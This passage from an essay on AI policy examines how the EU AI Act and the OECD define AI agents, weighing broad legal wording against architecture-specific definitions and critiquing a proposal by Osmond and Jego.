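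They call words such as "plan", "decide" and "perceive" anthropomorphic, on the grounds that a language model only predicts text. Yet their own proposed definition describes a system "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". These words would be hard to avoid. "Plan" has a workable meaning for a chess engine without any assumption that the engine is conscious. The practical difficulty is specifying what counts as planning.

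Osmond and Jego attribute the errors to a lack of engineers among the people who draft official texts, but offer little evidence about who drafted these texts. The OECD's 2026 paper, which they don't discuss, is a partial counterexample. According to PPC Land, the computer scientist Stuart Russell contributed to the paper, yet it still associates agentic AI with several agents, which Osmond and Jego consider a basic technical mistake.

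### Why officials prefer broad wording

The usual defence of broad definitions is that techniques change faster than laws. The European Commission calls the AI Act "flexible and future-proof", and *AI Agents*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the Act applies to AI systems whatever their architecture. If a legislature had defined agents in 2022 by Yao and colleagues' loop of one thought, one action and one observation, it would now have to decide whether the definition covers a model that submits a program to carry out thirty operations at once. Osmond and Jego take their proposed definition from the current documentation of six developers. It is general enough to outlast a particular loop, but only because it omits architectural detail, which they criticise others for leaving out.

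A broad definition can also impose little burden on the systems it covers if their duties depend on something else. Under the AI Act, those duties depend mainly on a system's purpose. When the Commission prepared the proposal, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. But an agent's purpose is a poor guide to what it can damage. A coding system used on an ordinary business project may fall outside the high-risk categories even if it can delete the company's records, while a much simpler program that ranks job applicants may fall inside them.

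Although the Act's definition is broad, its coverage has been disputed. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had asked whether the definition captures what agents do autonomously. It lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, but not actions. However, the list begins with "such as", so it isn't exhaustive, and a tool call is model-generated text, which one can reasonably call content or a decision. The Commission had confirmed by May 2026 that the Act covers AI agents, according to ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026).

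The OECD revised its definition after four years, even though the wording was broad. One of the words it added was "content", which is what language models produce.
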